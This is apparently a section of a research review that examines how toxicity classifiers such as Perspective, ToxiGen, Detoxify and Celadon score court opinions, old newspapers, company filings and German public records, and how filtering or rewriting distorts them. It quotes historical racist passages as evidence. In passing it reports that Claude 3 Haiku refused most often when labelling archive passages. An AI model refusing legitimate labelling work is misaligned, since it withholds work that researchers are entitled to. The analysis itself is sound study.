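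### The rise in flagged sentences in civil rights cases

Between 1950 and 1970, the share of sentences scoring above 0.5 rose sharply in the Court's civil rights cases. Henderson and colleagues also took the 97.5th percentile toxicity score from each opinion since 1875, which only 2.5% of the opinion's sentences exceeded, and averaged these scores by year. The averages for civil rights opinions began to climb in the late 1940s.

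In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), which ended official segregation in schools, the 97.5th percentile of sentence toxicity scores on Perspective was 0.535, so at least one sentence in 40 scored above 0.5. A filter that removed every document containing such a sentence would remove this opinion.

Henderson and colleagues think that many of these opinions quoted or mentioned racist laws before striking them down. That is plausible, but they did not count the quotations. Naming a group can also raise a score. Hartmann and colleagues cite early tests by Jigsaw in which "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. An opinion about segregated schools has to name racial groups repeatedly, often with words such as "Negro" and "colored" that were standard at the time. If those words cause most of the false alarms, teaching a classifier to recognise quotations would not prevent most of them.

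### Scores for *Hunter*, *Loving* and *Dred Scott*

Henderson and colleagues give all four classifiers' scores for one sentence from each of three well-known cases. The first, "The majority needs no protection against discrimination," is from *Hunter v. Erickson* (1969), which struck down a rule in Akron, Ohio, that made fair housing laws harder to pass than other laws. The second, from *Loving v. Virginia* (1967), which struck down bans on interracial marriage, quotes the Virginia statute that made such marriages a felony. The third, from *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857), states the Court's ruling that a free Black person whose ancestors had been slaves was not a citizen.

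| Case | profanity-check | Perspective | Detoxify | ToxiGen model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hunter* (1969) | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| *Loving* (1967) | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| *Dred Scott* (1857) | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.54 |

Henderson and colleagues warn that filtering whole documents could easily remove cases like *Hunter* and *Loving* while keeping *Dred Scott*. This could happen if one high-scoring sentence were enough to remove an opinion. With these scores, however, it would happen only with the ToxiGen model and a threshold between 0.54 and 0.81, because the other three classifiers scored the *Hunter* sentence close to zero. At a threshold of 0.5, those three would all flag the *Loving* sentence, and Perspective's score for the *Dred Scott* sentence is right at the threshold. At 0.7, Perspective would flag none of the three sentences.

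*Dred Scott* is also a very long opinion, and the table covers only one sentence of it. Elsewhere the opinion describes Black people as having "no rights which the white man was bound to respect". If that passage or any other scored above the threshold, the filter would delete *Dred Scott* too.

A stronger criticism is that all four classifiers scored *Loving* higher than *Dred Scott*. Any threshold that flagged the sentence in *Dred Scott* denying Black people citizenship would also flag the quotation in *Loving* from a law that the Court was striking down. Correcting the scores for prevalence wouldn't help, because it leaves their order unchanged.

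Henderson and colleagues suggest that archaic language may explain the low scores for *Dred Scott*. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) suggests that archaic language may have had the opposite effect on another old text, which a classifier scored as highly toxic. A simpler explanation for *Dred Scott* is that the sentence contains no insult or threat. It denies people citizenship in calm legal prose, which a tool trained to detect rude comments is unlikely to score as toxic. If so, the classifier isn't measuring what the user cares about, and more training on nineteenth-century English might not fix that.

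The ToxiGen model's score of 0.81 for the *Hunter* sentence is harder to defend under any definition of toxicity. The model was trained on sentences about minority groups, so it may have learned to associate words like "majority" and "discrimination" with toxicity. *SLAyiNG* (2025) found a similar tendency in a ToxiGen classifier, which flagged 31% of queer slang examples that had all been judged harmless. A classifier trained on Jigsaw's comment data flagged 8% of the same examples.

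### The effect of adding context

Henderson and colleagues also tested how surrounding text affects a sentence's score. They took the 5,000 sentences that the ToxiGen model rated most toxic, added the two sentences before and the two after (fewer at the start or end of a document), and had the model score each longer passage. On a scale of 0 to 100, the passages scored an average of 55 to 57 points lower than the sentences alone. That range is a 95% confidence interval, so chance variation between sentences can't explain the drop.

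The result could mean that a few harmless sentences are enough to hide a toxic one. Or the model may have recognized from the context that the sentence was a quotation, in which case the lower score would be correct. Henderson and colleagues accept that the second explanation accounts for some of the change, but they give examples where they think it clearly doesn't.

The result is also harder to interpret because they chose sentences with extremely high scores. Any such group will include many sentences that scored too high by accident, so almost any change to the input would lower the group's average, an effect known as regression to the mean.

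An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Let the average score be 10 points both for single sentences and for five-sentence passages, with the same spread, and let the selected sentences average 90. If the correlation between a sentence's score and its passage's score is 0.3, the selected sentences' passages should average about

10 + 0.3 × (90 − 10) = 34

The fall is 56 points, even though longer text does not score lower on average. Passages around low-scoring sentences would tend to score higher than the sentences themselves, balancing the fall. Adding context to a random sample of sentences would have shown whether the ToxiGen model behaves like this. Starting from sentences that people had labelled toxic would have been better, because a large fall would then probably be an error.

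The experiment shows that the ToxiGen model's classification of a sentence can depend heavily on where the program cuts the document. A filter that scores single sentences could therefore delete quite different court opinions from one that scores paragraphs. But the experiment can't show how much toxic content the model misses in longer passages. *LongGuard*'s tests of guard models are more direct evidence of that.

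Henderson and colleagues include seven examples in the appendix, two they chose and five they drew at random from the sentences the model rated toxic. They classify three of the five random examples as quotations, one as genuine use and one as ambiguous. Five examples are far too few for an estimate, but they suggest quotations could make up a large part of the 5,000.

The ambiguous example comes from a dry passage about government aid to religious schools. It scored 0.77 alone and 0.01 with context, and the lower score is surely right here. The random example of genuine use is a joke that expert witnesses are the worst kind of liar. Its score fell from 0.91 to 0.00 with context. The joke is an insult, but hardly the sort most filters aim to remove.

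A more worrying hand-picked example comes from Justice John Marshall Harlan's dissent in *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), which argues against racially segregated railway carriages. In the same passage, Harlan describes the Chinese as a race so different that the United States does not let them become citizens. The score fell from 0.78 to 0.03, while the score for a quotation from the statutes at issue in *Loving* fell only from 0.82 to 0.40.

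With the added context, Harlan's score fell further than the statute's. The opposite should have happened if the context had mainly helped the model recognise quotations, so the model does not seem to have used it that way, at least in these examples.

### Professional rules on epithets

Henderson and colleagues propose that developers take their filtering standard from the legal profession. Professional rules in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom prohibit overtly biased speech by judges and lawyers, and authorities regularly discipline those who use racist epithets. Most incidents involve spoken remarks or happen outside court. Opposing lawyers have an incentive to complain about any racist language in written documents.

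The legal profession allows judges and lawyers to quote epithets. Many discrimination cases depend on what somebody said, and judges commonly write out the offensive words from the evidence in full. Henderson and colleagues therefore expect epithets in the Pile of Law to appear mostly in quotations or historical material, but they did not measure how often this is true.

They propose this norm as a minimum for filtering, under which developers should remove derogatory terms that a writer uses intentionally but may keep those the writer only quotes. They conclude that current filters are not precise enough to apply it. A word list, for example, would remove far too much. Some legal scholars also dispute whether judges and teachers should spell out epithets at all.

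Henderson and colleagues make an exception for language models that train on short pieces of text. At the time, accessible models such as RoBERTa read at most 512 tokens. If a quotation filled most of that space, the model would learn from it as though the words were being used directly rather than quoted, so developers might need a stricter filter than the courts' own norm. This exception matters less as the pieces get longer. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) trained their models on sequences of 4,096 tokens, which can hold several pages around a quotation.

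The norm also barely addresses harmful ideas in polite language. It does not stop lawyers from using stereotypes, and Henderson and colleagues note that some feel professionally obliged to do so when it helps a client, for example in an asylum case. The *Dred Scott* sentence uses the ordinary racial vocabulary of its time, so a filter that removed only intentional epithets would probably keep it. By that standard, a filter clearly errs if it deletes *Loving* or *Hunter*, but not if it keeps *Dred Scott*. Anyone who thinks *Dred Scott* should be removed needs a broader definition of harm, and also has to decide whether a legal archive should omit one of the most important cases in American history.

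Henderson and colleagues report no toxicity scores for the rest of the Pile of Law. They do describe each source's norms, which vary a good deal. Professional offices edit modern federal bills, which makes offensive language unlikely, but some state codes still contain archaic laws with words that are now offensive. Members of Congress do not have to follow lawyers' professional rules, and the record of a debate may preserve their unparliamentary words. No formal rules governed the letters of the American founders. A false positive rate measured on Supreme Court opinions would therefore be a poor guide to the rates on other sources.

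Henderson and colleagues also tested a privacy filter, designed to remove personal health information from clinical notes, on administrative decisions about veterans' benefits and workers' compensation. It flagged something in virtually every decision. Dates alone appeared in 99% of them, and a decision about when an injury happened would make little sense without its dates. The privacy law that the tool applies does not bind either of the agencies that issued the decisions. The test did not involve a toxicity classifier, but it shows that a rule suited to one kind of document can flag almost every document of another kind.

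### Newer classifiers and legal text

Developers have continued to use comment-trained classifiers on corpora that include legal text. Kandpal and colleagues built the Common Pile, an eight-terabyte training corpus of openly licensed text. It includes 6.7 million American court cases, 2.7 million documents from the US Government Publishing Office and the records of the British Parliament. They list two small toxicity classifiers, trained on Jigsaw's comment data, among the filters for the corpus's non-code text, although the steps varied by source. They evaluated the filtered corpus by training language models on it and testing those models on general benchmarks. The scores would probably not reveal that a filter had removed some civil rights cases.

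No one appears to have repeated the Supreme Court test with newer classifiers, or to have run a similar one on parliamentary debates. Some recent benchmarks for guard models have a legal section, but they use different material. *ExpGuard* (2026), for example, uses prompts and responses about law, finance and medicine. A guard model that correctly handles a user's request for legal advice might still flag a judgment that quotes a threat.

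*Poly-Guard* (2025) reports false positive rates in a legal category organised by state bar, the body that regulates lawyers. The tool LLM Guard had a false positive rate of zero on the California set. A tool that never flags anything would get the same result, so the rate means little without the recall.

Parliamentary records may offer an easier way to get labels. In *Analysing Calls to Order in German Parliamentary Debates* (2026), Smirnova, Dan and Mayr used a rule-based method to find formal reprimands in 72 years of debates in Germany's Bundestag. A reprimand is the institution's judgment that a speaker broke its rules. Researchers could compare these judgments with a toxicity classifier's scores for the same speeches. The labels would be imperfect, because Smirnova and colleagues found that reprimands depend partly on who is presiding and fall disproportionately on certain members.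 They would still provide an outside standard for judging the classifiers, which the Supreme Court study lacked.

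## Digitised books and newspapers: a classifier retrained for the archive

Old books and newspapers rarely come with labels that an institution has already produced, such as parliamentary reprimands, so the French company Pleias had a language model label two million passages, then trained a small classifier called Celadon to reproduce the labels. Celadon usually gives a passage the same score as the language model does. Nobody knows how often those scores are right, because people labelled only about 15 passages.

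*Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) describes the collection that Celadon was built for, about two trillion tokens of openly licensed text for training language models. Its largest part, Open Culture, consists of 93 million documents, mostly scanned books and newspapers that are out of copyright. The documents average about 5,900 words, and many date from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Novels and newspapers share old wording, length and scanning errors with many official archives, though they are not institutional documents. Common Corpus also includes 6.8 million American legal cases that Harvard's law library digitised from its collection.

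Optical character recognition (OCR) software, which turns page images into text, makes mistakes such as "irom" for "from". These can be very common in old print. In a French newspaper passage from 1793, a Pleias tool could not match 41% of the seven-word sequences to French.

### Errors of an existing classifier

In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Catherine Arnett and colleagues at Pleias first tried a free classifier trained on modern web text. Many of the passages it rated most toxic were not toxic by the researchers' standards.

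The classifier gave a score of 0.99 to verses from Deuteronomy about food laws and tithes. Arnett and colleagues found nothing offensive in the verses, so they suspect the archaic language caused the high score. They may be right, but the verses forbid the Israelites to eat an animal that has died naturally while allowing them to sell it to a foreigner. Someone looking for bias based on origin could object to that.

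The inscription on a French church bell, printed in capitals with garbled accents, scored 0.97. The language, the capitals or the scanning errors could have caused this.

Another high-scoring passage ran together advice on discipline, a baking powder advertisement and a notice about the census. It included the phrase "fear, hate and strike", a Chinese proverb that a ruler must sometimes be deaf, and a comparison of the census takers with the standing army. Arnett and colleagues attribute the high score to words like "fear" and "army", but they did not test this by removing the words and scoring the passage again. The classifier also gave 0.99 to a newspaper report of a man cutting his mother's throat, although the report describes violence without encouraging it.

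These examples come from the top of the ranking, so they can't show how common false alarms were. Arnett and colleagues also did not measure how much toxic text the classifier missed. Still, errors with scores of 0.97 and 0.99 are hard to fix, because a threshold high enough to exclude the Bible verses would flag almost nothing.

### Labels from a language model

Retraining on the archive could solve two problems at once. The classifier would see the kind of text it has to score, and Pleias could choose a definition of toxicity that suited old documents. Arnett and colleagues used a scale with four levels:

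| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | Mentions stereotypes or violence objectively, without promoting them |
| 1 | Implies a biased belief or suggests violence indirectly |
| 2 | Clearly expresses a biased belief, but not aggressively |
| 3 | Promotes hatred or superiority, argues for a stereotype, or calls for violence |

Each passage gets a score in five categories: race and origin, gender and sexuality, religion, disability, and violence. An objective report of somebody's prejudice scores 0, so the labels distinguish between use and mention. Annotators also judged the ideas expressed rather than the mere presence of slurs.

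According to the paper, they labelled 15 passages, but its appendix prints 17, all from American newspapers. Arnett and colleagues then used these labels to choose a language model and refine its instructions. Of the three models they tried, Claude 3 Haiku refused most often and tended to score too high, while GPT-3.5 tended to score too low. They chose Llama 3.1, which they judged well aligned with the human labels. Adding worked examples to the instructions did not help, because it pushed the scores up.

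Llama 3.1 then labelled about two million passages from 13 collections in nine languages, including Latin. Pleias released the result as a dataset called ToxicCommons. Fewer than 5% of passages scored above 0 in most categories, but violence was the exception. Arnett and colleagues acknowledge that Llama was very sensitive to any description of a violent event, which is much the same complaint they had made about the existing classifier.

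Arnett and colleagues trained Celadon on about 640,000 of these passages. They limited the number of passages with a total score of 0 to at most the number with some toxicity, since harmless text would otherwise have dominated. During training, they also gave more weight to the score levels where Celadon made the most errors.

The second model, Celadon, was trained because it would run faster than Llama. On one processor, Celadon scored 100,000 passages in 5 minutes, while Llama took 3.4 hours. If Open Culture were split into 512-token passages and each took as long as those in the speed test, Celadon would need about two months on that processor and Llama nearly seven years.

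### Celadon's agreement with Llama

Arnett and colleagues tested Celadon on another 133,000 passages that Llama had labelled. They report plain accuracy, which is the share of passages that both models scored the same, and class-weighted accuracy, which counts each of the four score levels equally.

| Category | Plain accuracy | Class-weighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Race and origin | 95.1% | 73.4% |
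| Gender and sexuality | 95.5% | 71.4% |
| Religion | 93.1% | 72.9% |
| Disability | 98.5% | 69.7% |
| Violence | 79.9% | 74.5% |

Celadon has its highest plain accuracy and its lowest weighted accuracy on disability. Llama gave a disability score of 0 to 130,617 of the 133,298 test passages, so a program that always output 0 would be 98.0% accurate, only slightly below Celadon's 98.5%.

The weighted figure is the average of four separate rates. Celadon matched Llama on 99.3% of the passages that Llama scored 0, 57.4% of those it scored 1, 57.6% of those it scored 2 and 64.5% of those it scored 3:

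(99.3 + 57.4 + 57.6 + 64.5) / 4 = 69.7%

A program that always answered 0 would get 25% on this measure. Arnett and colleagues rightly call the plain figures misleading and prefer the weighted ones.

Neither figure shows how far Celadon's wrong scores were from the right ones, and some were far off. Llama gave 2,565 test passages the top score of 3 for racism, and Celadon scored 544 of them, or 21%, as 0. Celadon gave these passages a 0 about twice as often as a 2. Arnett and colleagues write that when Celadon is wrong, it most often picks the level just below the right one, which is true for violence but not for racism.

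If any score above 0 counts as a flag and Llama's labels count as correct, Celadon's recall for disability was 62% and its precision 65%. Precision would probably be lower on the archive itself, because the test passages had nearly the same mix of scores as the training set, from which Arnett and colleagues had removed much of the harmless text.

### The quality of the labels

All of these figures measure how closely Celadon's labels match Llama's, which the test treats as the correct answers. If Llama consistently mislabels a kind of passage and Celadon learns to do the same, the shared mistake counts as a success. The test therefore can't show which of the two is right more often, although Langlais and colleagues describe Celadon's performance as comparable to Llama's.

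Arnett and colleagues print examples of toxic text, and some of the labels look wrong. One passage is a demand that the state free women held in Catholic convents against their will. It is plainly hostile to priests, but Llama gave it the top score for gender bias and described the women as wanting to leave prison. Another passage, about voting in Utah, uses "Gentiles" for people who are not Mormons, which was ordinary usage there. Llama classed the word as overt discrimination and gave the passage the top score for religious bias. Retraining was supposed to reduce such mistakes about historical context.

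The human labels are too few to show how common such mistakes are. Even if Llama had agreed with people on all 15 passages, its true rate of disagreement could plausibly be as high as 18%. The 15 passages are also not an independent test, because Arnett and colleagues had used them to refine Llama's instructions. People gave none of the printed passages a score above 0 for religion or disability, so they confirmed no toxic examples in those two categories. The printed passages are all in English, although Celadon has to score text in nine languages.

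The human labels also contain errors. One newspaper item describes a shop fight in which two white men used a hammer and scale weights to knock out four drunken Native American men. The human score for violence is 0. The human score for bias about origin is 0 in the list of labels, with a note that the description is derogatory, but 2 in a table comparing people with the models. Llama scored the same item 3 for race, 3 for origin and 2 for violence, and its violence score seems closer to the written scale than the human one. For three other passages, the explanation of the human score refers to an offensive word for Chinese people that does not appear in the passage.

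Another problem is that some of the "newspaper" text may be modern. The American newspapers in the collection date from 1690 to 1963, yet one passage labelled as violent describes a terrorist who was radicalised online and recruits through social media. Another ends with a chatbot's refusal to continue. Both examples given for the top disability score also read like modern text.

The suspicious passages probably come from OCRonos, a language model that Pleias used to correct scanning errors before Llama labelled the text. Langlais and colleagues say that it rarely changes correct words but can rewrite badly damaged text rather than just correct it. Four of the ten printed examples look suspicious, which isn't a reliable estimate of the proportion in the whole dataset. But toxic passages about disability are so rare that even a modest number of invented ones could have shaped what Celadon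 learned.

Arnett and colleagues accept that human checking might have made the machine-generated labels more accurate, but they could not afford it and wanted to spare people from reading large amounts of toxic text. Even a few hundred checked passages, covering every category and language, would have revealed a good deal about the labels' accuracy. Arnett and colleagues also did not compare Celadon with the existing classifier on the same human-labelled passages, so the size of any improvement from retraining is unknown.

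### The rule for flagged passages

Arnett and colleagues try to limit false alarms in two ways. They set lenient thresholds, because Llama's labels and Celadon, which was trained to imitate them, might both be oversensitive. They also have a language model reread the flagged passages.

The thresholds apply to the sum of the five scores, which can run from 0 to 15:

- A sum of 0 to 3, with no single score of 3, counts as no toxicity.
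- A sum of 4 to 6, or one score of 3 with zeros elsewhere, counts as mild toxicity.
- A sum of 7 or more counts as toxic.

Two categories can contribute at most 6 points, so a passage has to score in at least three to count as toxic, however severe it is. A racist call for murder with the top score for both race and violence would count as mild, while a passage with scores of 2 for race, gender and religion and 1 for violence would count as toxic, although it didn't get the top score in any category.

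The software company Weights & Biases offers a scorer with the same five categories and the same scale. According to Weights & Biases' *Toxicity Scorer*, it flags a passage if any category scores 2 or more, or if the sum is at least 5. The two rules can disagree about identical scores:

| Scores | Sum | Pleias rule | Weights & Biases rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race 2 | 2 | No toxicity | Flagged |
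| Race 3, violence 3 | 6 | Mild | Flagged |
| Four categories at 1 | 4 | Mild | Not flagged |
| Race 2, gender 2, religion 2, violence 1 | 7 | Toxic | Flagged |

The choice of rule matters for institutional documents. The *Dred Scott* sentence denying citizenship to Black people expresses a racist belief in calm language. On this scale, it might score 2 for race and 0 for everything else. The Weights & Biases rule would then flag it, but Pleias's rule would not.

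A second reading can correct false alarms, but it can't recover toxic passages that Celadon missed, because only flagged passages are reread. At least for content warnings, it is also not an independent check, because Llama 3.1 writes them and may repeat the mistakes it taught Celadon. The instructions also introduce the passage as potentially problematic, which could bias the answer. The paper says that Llama should not be told which categories Celadon flagged, because this could influence it, but the printed instructions for content warnings say that this information will be provided.

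### Content warnings and rewritten text

For mildly toxic passages, the plan was to add a warning that explains why the content might be harmful. A language model trained on the passage would then also be trained on the explanation. If Llama classifies the passage as harmless, it writes a note saying so, which stays with the text. For the most toxic passages, a language model rewrites the text to remove the toxicity while keeping as much of the style and content as possible.

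The printed examples show that rewriting can badly distort a historical source. In one newspaper item, the writer says sarcastically that the government has become skilled at disposing of Black politicians in a way that pleases white Republicans. The rewrite says the government is skilled at "addressing the concerns of African American leaders", which nearly reverses the meaning. It also changes an accusation that votes were stolen into one that they were mishandled.

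In a second example, a reporter criticises white Southerners for living off the work of Black labourers. The rewrite calls the two groups "landowners" and "laborers", which removes the racial division the reporter was describing. People had given the two examples total scores of only 3 and 2. Under Pleias's rule, the first would have received a warning and the second would have stayed unchanged.

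Pleias' *Detoxifying the Commons* reports that about 1% of the data was rewritten. In a collection the size of Open Culture, that would be roughly 930,000 documents. Rewriting keeps more text than deletion does, which matters when old text is scarce. In a court archive, however, rewriting would be worse than deletion because it would leave a false version of the judgment in the record. Pleias left for future work the question of whether warnings and rewriting make language models less harmful.

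### Later releases of Common Corpus

Pleias does not seem to have followed this plan consistently. According to the public page for the November 2024 release (Pleias, *Common Corpus*), the company removed texts with high Celadon scores and texts containing slurs or other offensive terms. In *Announcing Common Corpus*, Pleias co-founder Anastasia Stasenko describes a process that either removed or rewrote harmful text, but she gives no figures for either. Langlais and colleagues say only that Celadon filtered harmful content before release.

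Removing every text that contains a slur also conflicts with the labels, because a newspaper that quotes a slur objectively can score 0 on the four-level scale. Arnett and colleagues had criticised word lists for ignoring context. In one of their newspaper collections, "bitch" always referred to an animal.

Users of Common Corpus would find it hard to undo these choices. The metadata that Langlais and colleagues list for each document, such as its date, language and licence, includes neither a toxicity score nor a mark for rewritten text, so a historian could not use it to find the altered documents. Developers who wanted a different threshold would have to run Celadon again, and the removed documents would still be missing.

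Langlais and colleagues warn that Celadon may not work on web text without adaptation. Its training passages came from books and periodicals, so its accuracy is also uncertain on the court opinions and company filings in Common Corpus. Other developers have since used it on German text.

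## Company filings and German public records: corpora declared low in toxicity

Two teams have run toxicity classifiers over large collections of formal text and concluded that the text is low in toxicity. *BeanCounter* (Wang and Levy, 2024) used Perspective on American company filings. *The German Commons* (Gienapp, Schlatt and colleagues, 2025) used Celadon on a German collection that includes court decisions and parliamentary papers. Nearly all the text got low scores, but neither team reports having people label the low-scoring text, so harmful passages may be rare or the classifiers may be missing them. The evidence is fairly good that company filings contain little crude abuse, but much weaker that they contain little harm expressed in polite or technical language.

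### The sentences scored in BeanCounter

American companies and investment funds file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which publishes them in its online system, EDGAR. Wang and Levy extracted more than 159 billion tokens from filings made between 1996 and 2023, and about 111 billion remained after they removed duplicates. The text includes annual reports, fund prospectuses, credit agreements and transcripts of shareholder meetings. Senior executives must certify their companies' disclosures, and false statements can lead to lawsuits. Wang and Levy therefore expected the text to be more accurate and less toxic than web pages.

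Wang and Levy tested the second expectation only on single sentences that name a demographic group, partly because toxic text is rare. In the training corpus for Meta's Llama 2, for example, only 0.2% of documents were labeled toxic. A random sample of filings could easily miss such text, so they looked where they thought it was most likely to appear.

The other reason was length. Wang and Levy expected toxicity classifiers to make mistakes on passages longer than the short texts they were trained on. After reading some of the results, they judged Perspective more accurate on single sentences than on longer snippets, and more accurate than a ToxiGen model. The sentences averaged 54 tokens, close to the length of Perspective's training texts.

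This choice suits the classifier but leaves out a lot of text. The search terms covered sex, sexual orientation, nationality, race and religion. Wang and Levy dropped "Black" and "white" because filings mostly use these words for other things, so a sentence insulting Black employees was tested only if it also contained another term on the list. Threats and insults that mention no group were not tested. One of the highest-scoring sentences describes two businessmen threatening each other, and it was included only because the speaker mentions a "Chinese chair".

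Many of the matching sentences don't refer to a group of people. For example, "American" is part of many company names, and "Christian" is a common first name. Such sentences are mostly harmless, and they lower the average score.

### The comparison with web text

For each search term, Wang and Levy drew the same number of sentences from the web corpus C4 and compared the average Perspective scores. These are five of the 25 terms for which they give results:

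| Term | Average in filings | Average in C4 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 0.008 | 0.039 | −80% |
| Asian | 0.012 | 0.053 | −77% |
| LGBTQ | 0.005 | 0.036 | −86% |
| gay | 0.032 | 0.094 | −66% |
| heterosexual | 0.054 | 0.139 | −61% |

The paper's introduction gives slightly different figures, describing the text around "Asian" as 72.4% less toxic and the text around "LGBTQ" as 88.8% less toxic. The averages match those in the table. For all 25 terms, the filings scored at least 59% lower than C4, and only the difference for "heterosexual" could plausibly be due to chance.

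The percentages are large partly because both averages are close to zero. An average of 0.053 could mean that one sentence in 20 is highly toxic and the rest are harmless, or that every sentence scores about 0.05 and none is toxic. The share of sentences above a threshold would distinguish these cases, but Wang and Levy report only averages and an overall median.

Wang and Levy also compare the filings' overall average of 0.009 with the 0.10 that DeepMind reported for the training text of its Gopher model. This comparison is much weaker than the one with C4. C4 is ordinary web text, yet its sentences containing "American" averaged only 0.039 in Wang and Levy's test, even though they had chosen sentences that were supposed to be riskier than average. DeepMind scored longer passages, probably with an earlier version of Perspective, so some of the tenfold gap may come from the method. The comparison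 with C4 avoids most of this problem because Wang and Levy scored single sentences containing the same terms from both collections.

### The highest-scoring sentences in the filings

Wang and Levy print 15 of the highest-scoring sentences for each type of group, keeping only one from any cluster of similar sentences. Under sex and gender, the top sentence from the filings is "We will purchase a semen and inoculate it into our female horses." Six more are about breeding, castrating or experimenting on animals. Four concern medicine or contraception, two define sexually explicit material, and one describes a target audience for advertising. Only one contains an insult, and it reports what somebody said to an employee. The matching list from C4 consists mostly of insults, slurs and pornography.

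These lists are the best evidence in the paper that filings contain little crude abuse. Perspective is good at detecting direct insults, so if the filings contained many insults about women or men, those would probably have scored higher than a sentence about horses. The lists also show that high Perspective scores are a poor sign of toxicity in this kind of text, since a filter that removed the top-scoring filings would mostly remove veterinary and medical ones.

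The list for sexual orientation is less reassuring. It includes a demand, apparently addressed to a company, to "Cease support of homosexual lifestyle and other deviant lifestyle behaviors". The demand is openly hostile to gay people, but its wording is formal and contains no swear words. It scored lower than "Grindr is for gay men" and a description of tree saplings as "asexual and fire retardant", so any threshold that flagged it would flag those too. This is only one sentence, however, and it did score high enough to make the list.

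### Celadon's scores on the German Commons

The German Commons contains about 155 billion tokens of openly licensed text from 41 sources. Gienapp and colleagues took up to 10,000 random paragraphs from each source, 385,467 in total, and scored them for toxicity with Celadon, a classifier that Pleias had trained on old books and newspapers.

Legal and political documents make up only about 4% of the collection's tokens, but they come from 16 of the 41 sources and could therefore account for as much as 40% of the sample. This makes the test more relevant to institutional documents than their share of tokens suggests. The legal sources are mainly German court decisions, and the political sources include debates and printed papers of the Bundestag and its predecessor, the Reichstag.

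| Category | Score 0 | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disability | 99% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gender and sexuality | 98% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Race and origin | 94% | 1% | 4% | 1% |
| Religion | 97% | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| Violence | 86% | 11% | 3% | 1% |

Gienapp and colleagues report that on average 95% of paragraphs scored 0, which is the average of the five figures in the first column. The share of paragraphs that scored 0 in every category is lower. It is at most 86%, and would be about 74% if the nonzero scores all fell on different paragraphs.

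They also write that Celadon grades each category from 0 to 7, that scores of 0 to 3 count as non-toxic, and that no paragraph scored above 3. The 0-to-7 scale is a mistake. According to *Toxicity of the Commons*, Celadon can only score a category 0, 1, 2 or 3, so no text could score above 3, however toxic it was.

The mistake probably comes from Pleias's rule for the sum of the five scores, which usually counts a total of 0 to 3 as no toxicity and 7 or more as toxic. The public model page, PleIAs' *Celadon Toxicity Classifier*, lists the five categories and includes code that picks one score for each, but it doesn't give the scale, so it would not have prevented the confusion.

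Pleias's rule treats a passage as at least mildly toxic if it gets a single 3, the score for text that promotes hatred or calls for violence. About 1% of the sampled paragraphs got a 3 for race and about 1% got a 3 for violence, very roughly 4,000 paragraphs each. Gienapp and colleagues counted all of these paragraphs as non-toxic. Weights & Biases uses a stricter rule that flags any category score of 2 or more. That rule would flag somewhere between 5% and 11% of the sample.

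Some of these high scores are surely false positives, because Celadon was trained on Llama's oversensitive labels for violence, and criminal courts have to describe the violence in the cases they judge.

Celadon may also miss a lot of toxic text. Even on text like its training data, it gave a 0 to about a fifth of the passages Llama had rated most racist. About a tenth of the passages Llama labelled came from German books and newspapers, and none of the 13 training collections consisted of court decisions or parliamentary debates. *Toxicity of the Commons* reports no separate accuracy for German.

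Gienapp and colleagues found negligible differences in toxicity between the collection's seven domains. This is surprising, because the domains range from court decisions to a web section with newspaper readers' comments and YouTube subtitles. A sentiment classifier rated 31.8% of web paragraphs as negative, compared with 16.4% of the whole sample, so the domains seem to differ in tone. Reader comments are only one of six web sources, so averaging may have hidden a difference in toxicity. Celadon, the toxicity classifier, may also be too insensitive to tell these kinds of text apart. Separate results for the comments and the court decisions would help to distinguish between these explanations.

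### Two explanations for a low score

A classifier can give a collection low scores because the text is clean or because it can't recognise the harm in formal wording. The share of flagged texts can't separate these explanations. Ignoring false alarms,

share flagged = prevalence × recall

Suppose a classifier flags 0.1% of the documents in each of two archives. In the first, 0.125% of documents are harmful and recall is 80%. In the second, 2% are harmful and recall is 5%. Harmful documents are 16 times as common in the second archive, but the two audits give the same result.

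Researchers could separate the explanations by taking insults that people have already labelled toxic and rewriting them in the style of a filing or a judgment, keeping the harmful idea the same. An invented comment such as "old people are useless, get rid of them" might become "The Company regards employees over sixty as being of no further value and intends to remove them." Readers would check that the new version is still demeaning before the classifier scored it. If the score fell from 0.8 to 0.02, for example, the low scores on real filings would be little evidence of whether they contain this kind of harm.

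Another test is to score formal documents known to be harmful. The German Commons may already contain some. One of its newspaper archives covers 1671 to 1994, and if it includes papers published under the Nazis, historians could easily pick out antisemitic articles. If a classifier gave those articles a toxicity score of 0, its scores could not show that the rest of the collection is clean.

Both tests measure recall only on the kinds of harm that researchers think to include. To find other kinds, people have to read a sample of the low-scoring text. Outsiders could start now with BeanCounter, because Levy's online collection, *BeanCounter* by bradfordlevy, includes a 46.4-million-row dataset of sentences that mention a group.

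### Toxic output after training on filings

Wang and Levy offer indirect evidence that the filings are low in toxicity. They trained two small language models, Pythia-1.4B and Phi-1.5, on another billion tokens each from BeanCounter. They then had the models continue about 100,000 sentence openings from the web and scored the continuations with Perspective, counting scores of at least 0.5 as toxic.

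| Model | Toxic outputs before | Toxic outputs after | Average score before | Average score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 5.79% | 3.85% | 0.130 | 0.112 |
| Phi-1.5 | 2.24% | 1.84% | 0.090 | 0.089 |

The share of toxic outputs fell by 33% for Pythia and 18% for Phi. Average scores fell by much less, about 14% and 2%.

Perspective scored both the filings and the model's outputs. If it can't detect hostility in business prose, a model that learned to write business prose would get lower toxicity scores even if it expressed the same ideas.

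That is probably not the whole explanation. If 15% of Pythia's outputs, chosen at random, had turned into filing-style prose with scores near 0.01, the average score would have fallen by about as much as it did. But the share of toxic outputs would have fallen by only 15%, less than half the actual drop. The further training seems to have mostly affected the highest-scoring outputs, where Perspective is more trustworthy, so the models probably did produce less crude language.

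It is less clear that BeanCounter was the cause, because Wang and Levy trained each model only once and did not train a comparison model on other text. A billion tokens of an encyclopedia might have had the same effect. Wang and Levy suggest, but did not test, that the models learned from civil arguments in the filings, such as a debate between PepsiCo's chief executive and a shareholder over donations to gay rights groups, or from companies' examples of conduct that breaks their ethics rules.

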